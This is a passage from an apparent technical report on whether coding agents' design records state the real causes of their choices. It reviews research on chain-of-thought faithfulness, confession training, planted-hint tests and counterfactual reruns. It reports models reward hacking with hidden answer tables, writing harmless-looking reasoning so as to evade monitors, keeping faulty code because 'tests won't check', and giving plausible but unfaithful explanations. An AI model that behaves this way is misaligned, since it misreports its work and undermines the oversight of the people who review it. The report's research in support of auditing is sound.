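Besides changing the request, developers can get fuller records by training the model differently. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after their main answer, and rewarded honesty in the confession separately from success at the task. Without that separation, a model could learn to hide a shortcut to protect its score. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the method and reports that the models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour.

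*Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work and switched on for the report. Training the adapter therefore can't make the model worse at its task. The paper contrasts this with confession training, which changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary work.

Two other studies give reasons for caution, although both concern hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models, not design choices. *AuditBench* (2026) gave each model one of 14 such behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and found that further training made the models confess less often. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), confession rates varied greatly with the behaviour and the wording of the question. One model with no implanted behaviour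 still gave a specific, alarming confession, whose details largely followed from the question. A confession therefore still needs to be checked against the log or the code.

Specification satisficing may also be hard to address with confession training. A model can confess only the shortcomings it recognises, and an agent that has reinterpreted a requirement may judge that it complied.

### Deciding what to record

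Fuller records take longer to read. Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off by adding different summaries to agents' reports and asking about details that a reader could not otherwise infer. With an ordinary summary, which had a median length of 1,573 characters, the score was 3.1%. A summary focused on the kinds of information missing from earlier reports raised it to 60.2% but was more than three times as long. When they kept that summary to about the length of the ordinary one, the score was 11.0%, so better selection helped, but most of the improvement required more text.

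If agents record every small assumption, there will be too many to manage. Wu's tasks averaged 3.8 assumptions in 10.7 lines of code. At that rate, the 21,000-line program that Leith studied would contain more than 7,000 assumptions. Wu argues that a missed assumption is worse than a false one, which a developer can quickly reject. That argument is reasonable for a list of four, but nobody will carefully review thousands.

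A team therefore needs a threshold for which decisions to record. Zimmermann (2021), in *ADR = Any Decision Record?*, offers a test with seven criteria: whether the decision carries business risk, concerns an important stakeholder, affects the whole system, is new to the team, or involves an unusually demanding quality requirement, outside dependencies or something that has caused trouble before.

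Zimmermann adds that some decisions that fail the test, such as a rule for naming files, are still worth recording. The agent's rule of deleting email after three failed attempts would pass the test on business risk alone, even though it may be only one line of code. But an agent can't apply the test to a choice it didn't notice making.

If the agent decides which of its choices are significant enough to record, it also decides which ones a reviewer sees. An auditor who finds no ADR about deleted email can't tell whether the agent considered the rule minor or overlooked it. AssumptionMiner has a similar weakness, because its model rates the severity of each assumption and a busy team might look only at those rated high.

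A program can check some rules, such as requiring an ADR for every new library, without relying on the agent's judgement. A similar rule for code that deletes customer data would catch the deleted email, but neither rule would catch significant choices that nobody anticipated. A reviewer could look for those by reading a random sample of code changes that have no ADR.

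## Is the recorded reason the one that produced the choice?

ADR 7 gives the requirement for 500 jobs per second as the reason for choosing Redis. Even if that requirement is real and Redis meets it, the agent may have chosen Redis for some other reason. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens in ADRs written by coding agents. The closest evidence comes from experiments that test whether the text a model writes reflects what caused its answer, using exam questions, arithmetic and bug fixes.

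### How a sound reason can be idle

Suppose the company already has a text-message service that uses a Redis queue. The agent opens that service's code, copies its structure for email and then writes ADR 7. The recorded reason is sound, because the email service does have to handle 500 jobs per second and Redis can do it. But the reason is idle, meaning it played no part in the choice. The agent would also have picked Redis for 5 jobs per second, and it would have picked PostgreSQL if the text-message service had used it. This is plausible because the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested almost always copied existing code when they made small choices.

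A recorded reason that played no part in the choice can mislead a reader even when it supports the design. Someone who believes ADR 7 would expect the agent to choose something simpler for a service with little traffic, and might let it make that choice unsupervised. They would also have no cause to ask whether a design for text messages suits email. It might not, for example, if the text messages were adverts and the company didn't mind losing some.

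For the reason in ADR 7 to be the real one, three links have to hold:

- From the computation to the visible reasoning: what the model writes while it works has to reflect the internal computation that produces its output. This link fails if the text-message code pushes the model towards Redis and the reasoning mentions only speed.
- From the visible reasoning to the choice: the choice has to depend on what the model wrote. This link fails if the model would have picked Redis whatever its written comparison concluded.
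- From the computation and the reasoning to the ADR: the record has to pass on what mattered. This link fails if the model reasons that it should copy the text-message service, and the ADR gives only the 500 figure.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can test whether visible reasoning reflects the computation by adding an influence that they control. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

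1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the visible reasoning mentions the hint.

Only the hint differs between the two runs, so apart from occasional random variation, it must have caused the switch. If the reasoning does not mention the hint, it has left out a cause. Passing this test does not show that the reasoning is complete, however, because a model could mention every planted hint and still omit other influences.

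Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one version, they gave the models a prompt containing example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on a new question when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the explanations never mentioned the arrangement.

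Neither was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic tested two reasoning models in 2025 for *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Training models to reason did seem to help. Barez and colleagues cite another 2025 study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, 7%. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question and then gave the hinted answer.

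In the largest recent test, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The cases came from 12 open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young then used three methods to decide whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgment.

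| Method | All 12 models | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 text patterns, such as a reference to the professor's suggestion | 74.4% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| The same patterns, then a vote by three language models on the remaining cases | 82.6% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, deciding whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the method with the vote and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The methods disagree most on hints that cited a professor, with rates of 97.3% and 53.9%. Reasoning can mention the professor's opinion without presenting it as a reason, and only Claude Sonnet 4 had instructions to check for that difference. An ADR that mentions in passing that the text-message service uses Redis would raise the same problem.

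For this reason, the rise from 25% or 39% in 2025 to about 70% or more in 2026 is not good evidence that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the method, although the prompts and model versions also differed. Under every method, models sometimes left out a hint that changed their answer.

The hints in these tests are deliberately misleading, and some claim to come from a stolen answer key. Copying a neighbouring service is ordinary good practice, so an agent might mention it more readily. But the hint most like following existing code, which pointed the model to an earlier answer, had the lowest acknowledgement rate in Young's data. By Claude Sonnet 4's classification, the reasoning acknowledged that hint as a reason in only 35.5% of 650 cases.

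Outside researchers cannot easily repeat these tests on the agents most teams use, because they rarely have access to the original reasoning.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers with access to a model's internals can compare its explanation directly with its computation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined features that work like a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with features that calculate sums. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

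The school method does give 95, so a reader who checked the explanation by repeating the sum would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who runs a load test and finds that Redis handles 500 jobs per second has confirmed that the recorded reason supports the choice, but not that the agent chose Redis for that reason.

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the result is most relevant to ADRs that an agent writes after the code. The same research also covers a case of reasoning written before the answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation that used the value 0.8 and ended in 4. The researchers traced this value and found that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing 0.8 because it would lead to 4. An agent could likewise write a comparison of Redis and PostgreSQL before touching the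 code, with figures that favor the database it was going to use anyway.

Barez and colleagues suggest that a language model's explanation differs from its computation because the model processes many things in parallel, and several routes can lead to the same answer. Written reasoning is a single sequence of steps, so it can describe only part of this. They acknowledge that the evidence for this account comes mainly from smaller models.

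These two cases show what can happen but don't establish how often. Tracing even one short answer takes a lot of work, and a database choice that follows several hundred tool calls would be much harder to trace.

### Paths through and around the reasoning

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) distinguish two paths that information can take from the prompt to the answer. It can pass through the reasoning, or it can go directly. If it goes directly, the reasoning may look plausible without having carried the information that mattered.

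In the email service, the prompt P includes the user's request and every file the agent has read. C is the visible reasoning (the chain of thought) and A is the choice of database. Jia and colleagues require three properties of faithful reasoning. In their notation, H measures uncertainty, and I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

| Property | Definition | How the reasoning behind ADR 7 could lack it |
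|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A given C) is low, so the reasoning leaves little doubt about the answer. | It lists the advantages of both databases, and a reader could not predict which one the agent will pick. |
| Completeness | I(P; A given C) is close to zero, so the prompt reveals nothing more about the answer to someone who knows the reasoning. | It does not mention the text-message service, and knowing about that service would help a reader predict Redis. |
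| Necessity | Changing C changes A. | The agent would install Redis even if someone rewrote the comparison in favour of PostgreSQL. |

Reasoning can have one of these properties without the others. The idle reason in ADR 7 is sufficient, because anyone who reads that the queue must be very fast would predict Redis. It is neither complete nor necessary, but a reader cannot judge either property from the reasoning alone.

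Researchers can only approximate these properties. One measure of necessity asks how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's internal representation of each word:

necessity ≈ sensitivity to the words of the reasoning ÷ sensitivity to all words

Jia and colleagues tested their measures on two models, using science questions that included hints. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's did so in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order. A different measure of necessity, which prevents the answer from drawing on the reasoning and records how far the answer's probabilities shift, ranked them in the opposite order. One correctly ordered pair of models is weak evidence for a measure, so a team could not yet rely on these measures to check an ADR.

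In the same paper, Jia and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, to repair faulty programs, and rewarded it for passing tests it could see. The model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. It eventually passed nearly all the visible tests, but its success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never contained the table. An ADR based on such reasoning could describe a bug fix that never happened.

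A modified training method, in which only the reasoning text contributed directly to what the model learned, made the table of answers appear in the reasoning much more often, so a reader could see the model cheating. The main count came from a program that searched the reasoning for table code, so it could miss a table described in plain words. The behavior of a small model that researchers rewarded for cheating is also weak evidence of how often commercial agents do this. A reviewer can find a table of answers in the code, but the code doesn't show what led the agent to choose Redis.

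### When reasoning steps affect the answer

Two studies from September 2026 test whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes down. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions a model had answered correctly in several written steps. They introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model then reached a wrong answer, the step was load-bearing, meaning the answer depended on it. If the model ignored the error and still reached the right answer, the step was decorative. In other cases, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

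| Type of question | Accuracy before any change | Ignored the error | Corrected the error | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The written steps mattered more on questions that the model found harder. Changing a number misled the model in 3.9% of cases in school mathematics and 64.5% in puzzles with long arithmetic, so the kind of error does not explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek followed far fewer errors, between 2.7% and 16.8% depending on the type of question.

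The exact rates are less certain than the order of the tasks. Two people who labelled a random sample counted the model as following the error in 24% of the puzzles, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Their figures were 15% for exam questions and zero for school mathematics. The split between ignoring and correcting an error also changed greatly with the instructions given to the labelling model.

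Editing the text has a further weakness. A model that changes its answer may just be responding to a text that no longer makes sense. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore changed the model's internal activity and left the words alone. Their questions required a model to follow a chain of two to six facts about invented words and to write down each result. For each step, they did the following:

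1. They changed one fact in the prompt so that the step would give a different result, and ran the model.
2. They saved its internal activity at the words where it stated that result.
3. They ran the original prompt again and inserted the saved activity at the matching words.
4. They counted the step as load-bearing only if the final answer became the one that the changed fact implies.

In Qwen3-4B, the answer depended on 76.9% of the written steps. Inserting the same activity at random positions produced the predicted answer in 11.3% of cases, and changing the underlying fact produced it in 83%, so the written steps accounted for most of the possible effect. Editing the text of the same steps gave a higher estimate, 88.2%. This text test overstated the role of the steps most on the easiest questions, by about 20 percentage points.

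The two studies' findings on difficulty conflict. Qwen3-4B's steps mattered about equally in short and long chains. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of load-bearing steps fell from 68.4% with two facts to 29.7% with six, the opposite of what Jia and Mu's findings would suggest. The studies may differ partly because a model can often solve a school mathematics problem directly from the question, while a chain of invented facts is hard to follow without notes. That could explain the high figures in Qwen3-4B, but not the decline in the smaller model.

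Many architectural choices may be easy for a model, in the sense that it can make them without writing out its reasoning. Choosing a queue can commit a team for years, but a model can name Redis immediately from its training data. It is more likely to need written steps to trace a fault through five files. If written reasoning matters most when the model needs it to reach an answer, the reasoning recorded for familiar, important choices could have less influence on the outcome than the reasoning recorded for an obscure bug fix. This goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters answering short questions.

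A model may also settle on its answer before it has finished reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites a study by Boppana and colleagues, who examined models' internal activity and found that models often commit to an answer early and keep writing. The coding runs that Wang and colleagues analysed are consistent with this. Depending on the model, the agent in 30 to 49 of 100 runs made a claim in the first tenth of the session about how the fix would work. One agent described its fix in step 1 of 63, before it had run any command. It took the fix from the task description, so starting early was not a mistake. But a comparison that an agent writes later in such a run matters only if it could still change the choice.

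Wang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a causal test with coding agents. They replayed failed runs up to the moment before the agent submitted its code, then sent a message correcting false claims. The agents usually fixed the related defects. The median revision changed 13 lines, compared with 101 in the original code, so the agents did not start over. Wang and colleagues conclude that the false claims had caused the defects.

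The replays do not quite establish that. The message told the agent something relevant to the defect, and the agent might have used this to fix the defect, whatever had caused it. A stronger test would correct the claim before the agent wrote the code. Wang and colleagues avoided this test because the new code might differ too much from the old to compare.

Some defects did not stem from a false claim. In one failed run, the agent's reasoning correctly listed a function among those to move to a new file, but the agent deleted it from the old file and never added it to the new one. A record based on that reasoning would describe a sensible plan that the agent did not carry out.

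### From the reasoning to the record

An ADR can omit a reason even when the agent's reasoning contains it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* gives some idea of how much a reader can miss. Young took 10,506 cases in which the 12 open-weight models had given a hinted answer, and searched the reasoning and the answer shown to the user separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
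|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Models varied widely in how often they mentioned the hint only in their reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6% of cases and Step-3.5-Flash in 94.7%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint. Models mentioned a professor's opinion in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases, but they usually left an unethically obtained answer key out of the answer.

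These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. The reasoning is much longer than the answer, so it has more chances to contain a given word, and some words on the list, such as "source" and "pattern", have ordinary uses. The models also had to answer a question, not list their reasons. An ADR is supposed to give reasons, so an agent writing one may include more of them.

However, an ADR is also expected to give reasons that look respectable, and the reasons in an agent's visible reasoning don't always look that way. In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent kept a faulty line because "tests won't check". In another, an agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It considered whether tags were case-sensitive and settled on "Probably exact." The program converts tags to lower case before saving them, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing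 it in capitals. An ADR might state only that tags are case-sensitive, without recording that this was a guess.

A team can look for such differences reliably only if it has the original reasoning and not just a summary.

### The dispute over visible reasoning as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat visible reasoning as an explanation without separate evidence. They define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer. It need not describe every internal computation. They worry that many researchers skip such evidence. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers involving chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that depend on the reasoning being a true account. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

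Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests count an incomplete account as a false one. Any short text has to leave things out, and reasoning that omits a hint may still describe part of what led to the answer. They do not claim that visible reasoning is always faithful.

They offer several kinds of evidence. First, they replaced all of the reasoning with three dots in cases where it had not mentioned the hint. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had mattered in those cases. Second, they had models answer the same question repeatedly. When the hint cited a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts by Gemma-3-4B would mention the hint was close to 90%. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and repetition hardly helped with hints in the formatting or metadata.

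Third, they measured how much of a hint's effect passes through reasoning that never mentions it. They had each model reason about a question with and without the hint, then combined the pieces in different ways. Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over many questions:

direct effect = p(with hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written under the hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

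When the hint cited a professor, the indirect effect, which is the hint's influence on the answer through the reasoning, was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning moved the model towards the professor's answer even when it never mentioned the professor.

This is good evidence that reasoning can influence an answer while omitting what prompted it. The same could happen in the email service. The text-message code might lead the agent to write mostly about speed, and the argument about speed might then settle the choice of Redis. In that case, the reason in ADR 7 would have influenced the choice, but the record would still omit the text-message service. A reader who wants to know why the agent chose Redis needs that fact, whether the omission is called unfaithful or incomplete. Repeated attempts are also little help to a team that has one ADR from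 one session.

Zaman and Srivastava's experiments depend on detecting whether reasoning mentions a hint, but the model they used for this was poor at it. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the tests with the dots and with another method on cases that contained no hint-related words, and reached the same conclusions.

The cautious position of Barez and colleagues seems the better starting point for ADRs, because a reader usually cannot run any of these tests and does not know which influences to look for. The critics do show, however, that a low score on a hint test does not prove that the stated reasoning played no part in the model's answer.

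Visible reasoning can also be useful without being a full explanation. A person or program checking it for misbehaviour needs only some sign of the problem. Barez and colleagues discuss research suggesting that this kind of monitoring works best on hard tasks, where a model has to write down intermediate steps to succeed and so has more difficulty hiding a complicated plan. They cite work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI that used visible reasoning to detect agents cheating on their tasks.

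Jia and Mu point out the drawback that on hard tasks a model tends to follow a wrong step through to the end, so a monitor has to act before the model finishes. Timing matters less to a reviewer who sees the design afterwards and can still reject it. For that reviewer, a remark such as "tests won't check" is a good reason to inspect the code, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the design is sound.

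Training can remove even these signs. Baker and colleagues found that when a monitor's verdict counted towards a model's reward, the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating. A developer who rewarded agents for ADRs that reviewers find convincing would run a similar risk, because the reward would depend on how the reasons look, not on whether they produced the choice.

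## How can a recorded reason be tested?

If the load of 500 jobs per second really led to the choice of Redis in ADR 7, an agent that never sees the figure should choose Redis less often. A team can check this with a counterfactual rerun, in which the agent runs again from a point before the choice with one factor changed. The planted-hint experiments use the same logic, but here the factor comes from a real session and nobody knows in advance whether it mattered.

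### Explanations as predictions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps a person predict the model's other answers. They call this counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly, because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about penguins. If it answers that penguins can't fly, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions. The main measure is:

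precision = predictions that match the model's answers ÷ all predictions the explanation supports

The explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, which Chen and colleagues consider low. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations. These are old models, but the second result is a reason not to treat a reviewer's approval of an ADR as evidence that the recorded reason is the real one.

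The equivalent test for ADR 7 is whether the agent really picks something simpler when the load is only 5 jobs per second.

Newer models do somewhat better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

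gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 78%, for example, the gain would be 8 of a possible 30 points, or 27%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

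An ADR may therefore contain information about how an agent chooses, but most of the possible improvement was not achieved even for short questions with two possible answers. A team would have to run the agent to find out whether a particular ADR contains such information.

### How to run the test

For ADR 7, a counterfactual rerun has five steps:

1. Restore the project's files, the agent's conversation and any running programs to a point before the agent chose a queue.
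2. Decide what counts as choosing Redis, such as adding a Redis library to the project, so that a program can count it.
3. Let the agent continue from this point many times with nothing changed. These runs are the baseline.
4. Remove the load figure, leave everything else alone, and run the agent the same number of times.
5. Compare how often the agent chose Redis.

The original session can't serve as the baseline because the same model with the same input can produce different outputs. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted 143 runs of agents doing back-office work such as refunds, without changing anything. In 40 of them, the agent did not reach its original outcome, success or failure, in at least four of five restarts.

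Canale and Soulis tested whether replacing one action would make a failed run succeed. As a control, they replayed the agent's original action through the same restore procedure and subtracted the success rate of those runs from the replacement's. Without this control, they would have credited the replacement with successes that came from trying again. The unchanged runs in step 3 are the equivalent control for ADR 7.

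It can be hard to find a point before the choice, because the agent may install Redis at step 60 but have settled on it at step 12. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reruns an agent from successive steps to find the last one from which the outcome still changes. If reruns from step 10 sometimes end with PostgreSQL, but reruns from step 15 always end with Redis, the agent committed to Redis between those steps. The size of the effect at each step is a poor guide, because restarting early also repeats every later decision, which can make an irrelevant early step seem important. Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes.

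The edit also has to change every copy of the factor. If the agent has already read the requirements file, the figure has to be deleted from both the file and the conversation, because the agent may read the file again. The simplest solution is to return the conversation to a point before the agent read the file, then delete the figure from the file. Any code the agent had already written based on the figure would also have to be removed.

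The test takes less compute if it stops after one decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes keeping the earlier part of a run fixed, editing only what the model sees at one point, and comparing repeated samples of its next action. This avoids differences that arise later for unrelated reasons. The method suits a choice the agent makes in one step, but would miss one that emerges over twenty steps.

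### A worked example

The following results are invented. The team reruns the agent 30 times in each of three conditions. In the third, the team removes a text-message service file that mentions Redis.

| Condition | Runs that chose Redis | Share (95% interval) | Fall from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 28 of 30 | 93% (79% to 98%) | |
| Load figure removed | 27 of 30 | 90% (74% to 97%) | 3 points (−13 to 20) |
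| File that mentions Redis removed | 9 of 30 | 30% (17% to 48%) | 63 points (40 to 78) |

The intervals show how much the results could reflect chance. The familiar formula, which assumes a bell-shaped distribution, would put the baseline between 84% and 102%, which is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against that formula for small samples and recommends more suitable alternatives. The table uses Wilson intervals, as Shah does for single proportions. For a share p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are:

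(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the difference d between the baseline share p₁ and another share p₂, a standard method combines their Wilson limits, with l for lower and u for upper:

lower limit = d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit = d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The agent chose Redis far less often without the file, and even the low end of the interval is a drop of 40 percentage points. ADR 7 doesn't mention the file, so it leaves out a major influence on the choice.

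The result for the load figure is weaker. The difference is a single run, and the interval includes both zero and a fall of 20 points. The team can conclude that the figure was not the main influence while the file was present, but cannot rule out some effect. With 300 runs per condition and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between −1 and 8 points.

The agent also chose Redis in nine runs without the file, so the file is not the only influence on its choice. The load figure or a tendency learned in training might be another.

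These percentages describe what the agent tends to do, whereas ADR 7 makes a claim about one session. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) similarly distinguishes the general claim that smoking causes cancer from the specific claim that David's smoking caused his cancer. The original session could have been an unusual one in which the load figure determined the choice. The reruns make that less likely but can't rule it out.

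### When removing a reason changes nothing

A factor can matter even if removing it makes no difference. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of a forest fire where an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either would have been enough to start the fire. The forest still burns if only one of them is removed, so a test that removes one factor at a time would miss both causes. Testing each factor with the other absent shows that the fire then depends on it.

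Removing one input at a time can miss an input's effect when another is enough to produce the same choice. Suppose the agent had chosen Redis in 28 of 30 reruns at baseline, 28 of 30 without the load figure, and 28 of 30 without the file. The team might conclude that neither mattered. If the agent then chose Redis in only 2 of 30 reruns with both removed, the team would know that either one had been enough on its own.

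In the worked example, removing the file had a large effect, so the load figure was not a full substitute for it. But the team tested the figure only with the file present, so it still needs a fourth condition with both removed. If the agent then chose Redis in about 9 of 30 runs, there would be no sign that the figure mattered with or without the file. If it chose Redis in none, the figure would account for a difference of 30 percentage points without the file, with an interval from 12 to 48. The reason in ADR 7 would then have some influence on the agent, although the file usually masks it.

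A cause is harder to test when a backup would have produced the same result. In an example Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers hadn't. Halpern's solution is to imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

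An agent could likewise copy the choice of Redis from the text-message service at step 10 and never open the requirements file. Without the text-message code, it might have read about the 500 jobs in that file and chosen Redis for speed. In that case, an ordinary rerun without the code would still end with Redis, so the code would appear to have had no effect. To follow Halpern's approach, the team would remove the code and also keep the agent from reading the requirements, because it didn't read them in the original session. The event log would show that the agent never opened the file.

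Testing every combination of factors quickly becomes impractical. Ten factors have 1,024 combinations, so running each combination 30 times would take 30,720 runs. A team has to guess which few factors are worth testing, and can miss the one that influenced the choice.

### CHIVE

The largest set of such tests so far comes from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers and edits the prompts to find out what causes it. It has four steps:

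1. Sample: the model answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen: another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it.
3. Investigate: an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and counts how often the behaviour occurs.
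4. Verify: a separate judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, and in 1 of 30 after the investigating agent renamed the parameters a and b. Further edits showed how the two names worked together:

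| Parameter names | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| max and min | 87% |
| a and min | 17% |
| max and offset | 7% |
| a and b | 3% |
| upper and lower | 57% |

This is the reverse of the forest fire, because the error mostly needs both names. Replacing only "max" lowers the error rate by 70 points, and replacing only "min" lowers it by 80. These effects add up to 150, but replacing both names lowers the rate by only 84. For such cases, Shah recommends Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over the situations in which the other factors are present or absent. The effect of "max" is 70 points with "min" present and 4 without it, an average of 37. The effect of "min" is 80 points with "max" present and 14 without it, an average of 47. The two averages add up to 84, the effect of replacing both names.

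Another case resembles ADR 7 more closely. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers and cited the show's success in its visible reasoning. When the investigating agent moved the show from the start of the list to the end, Qwen3-8B picked it in only 4 of 30. The show was equally successful in both positions, so its success can't explain the difference. Similarly, a coding agent that picked Redis because it came first in a list of options could write that it chose Redis for speed.

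An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating and judging models, not counting the cost of running the model under study. At that price, a team could afford to test a reason given in response to a short prompt.

### Attempts to predict the result without a rerun

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict an edit's effect. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools. Activation oracles answer questions about the internal activity, natural-language autoencoders describe it in words, and sparse autoencoders break it down into labelled features.

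None of the tools helped. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Opus scored 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of them. The tools' output often described both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never linked them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal connection for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. These tools have helped researchers find behaviours deliberately trained into models, but they can't yet replace a rerun to find out which part of a prompt mattered.

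Training worked better. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of CHIVE's experiments to train two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. They then tested each model on a different task, predicting whether removing a planted hint would change the model's answer. When the hint was a user's opinion about a personal dispute, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to about 86%. With hints in exam questions, it rose from 50% to 65%. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved less on opinions, from 50% to about 55%, and rose from 59% to 72% on exam questions.

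The gains don't seem to come from the model having special insight into its own workings, because a second model trained on the same data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. Training models to write full explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but strong models were misled by them because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. An ADR is more like a full explanation than a yes-or-no answer.

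Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations, finding that models explained their own answers better than other models could. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks, since Mayne's team used tidy descriptions with a few listed features, while CHIVE is used to find odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. A coding session is more like those open-ended conversations.

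### Long coding sessions

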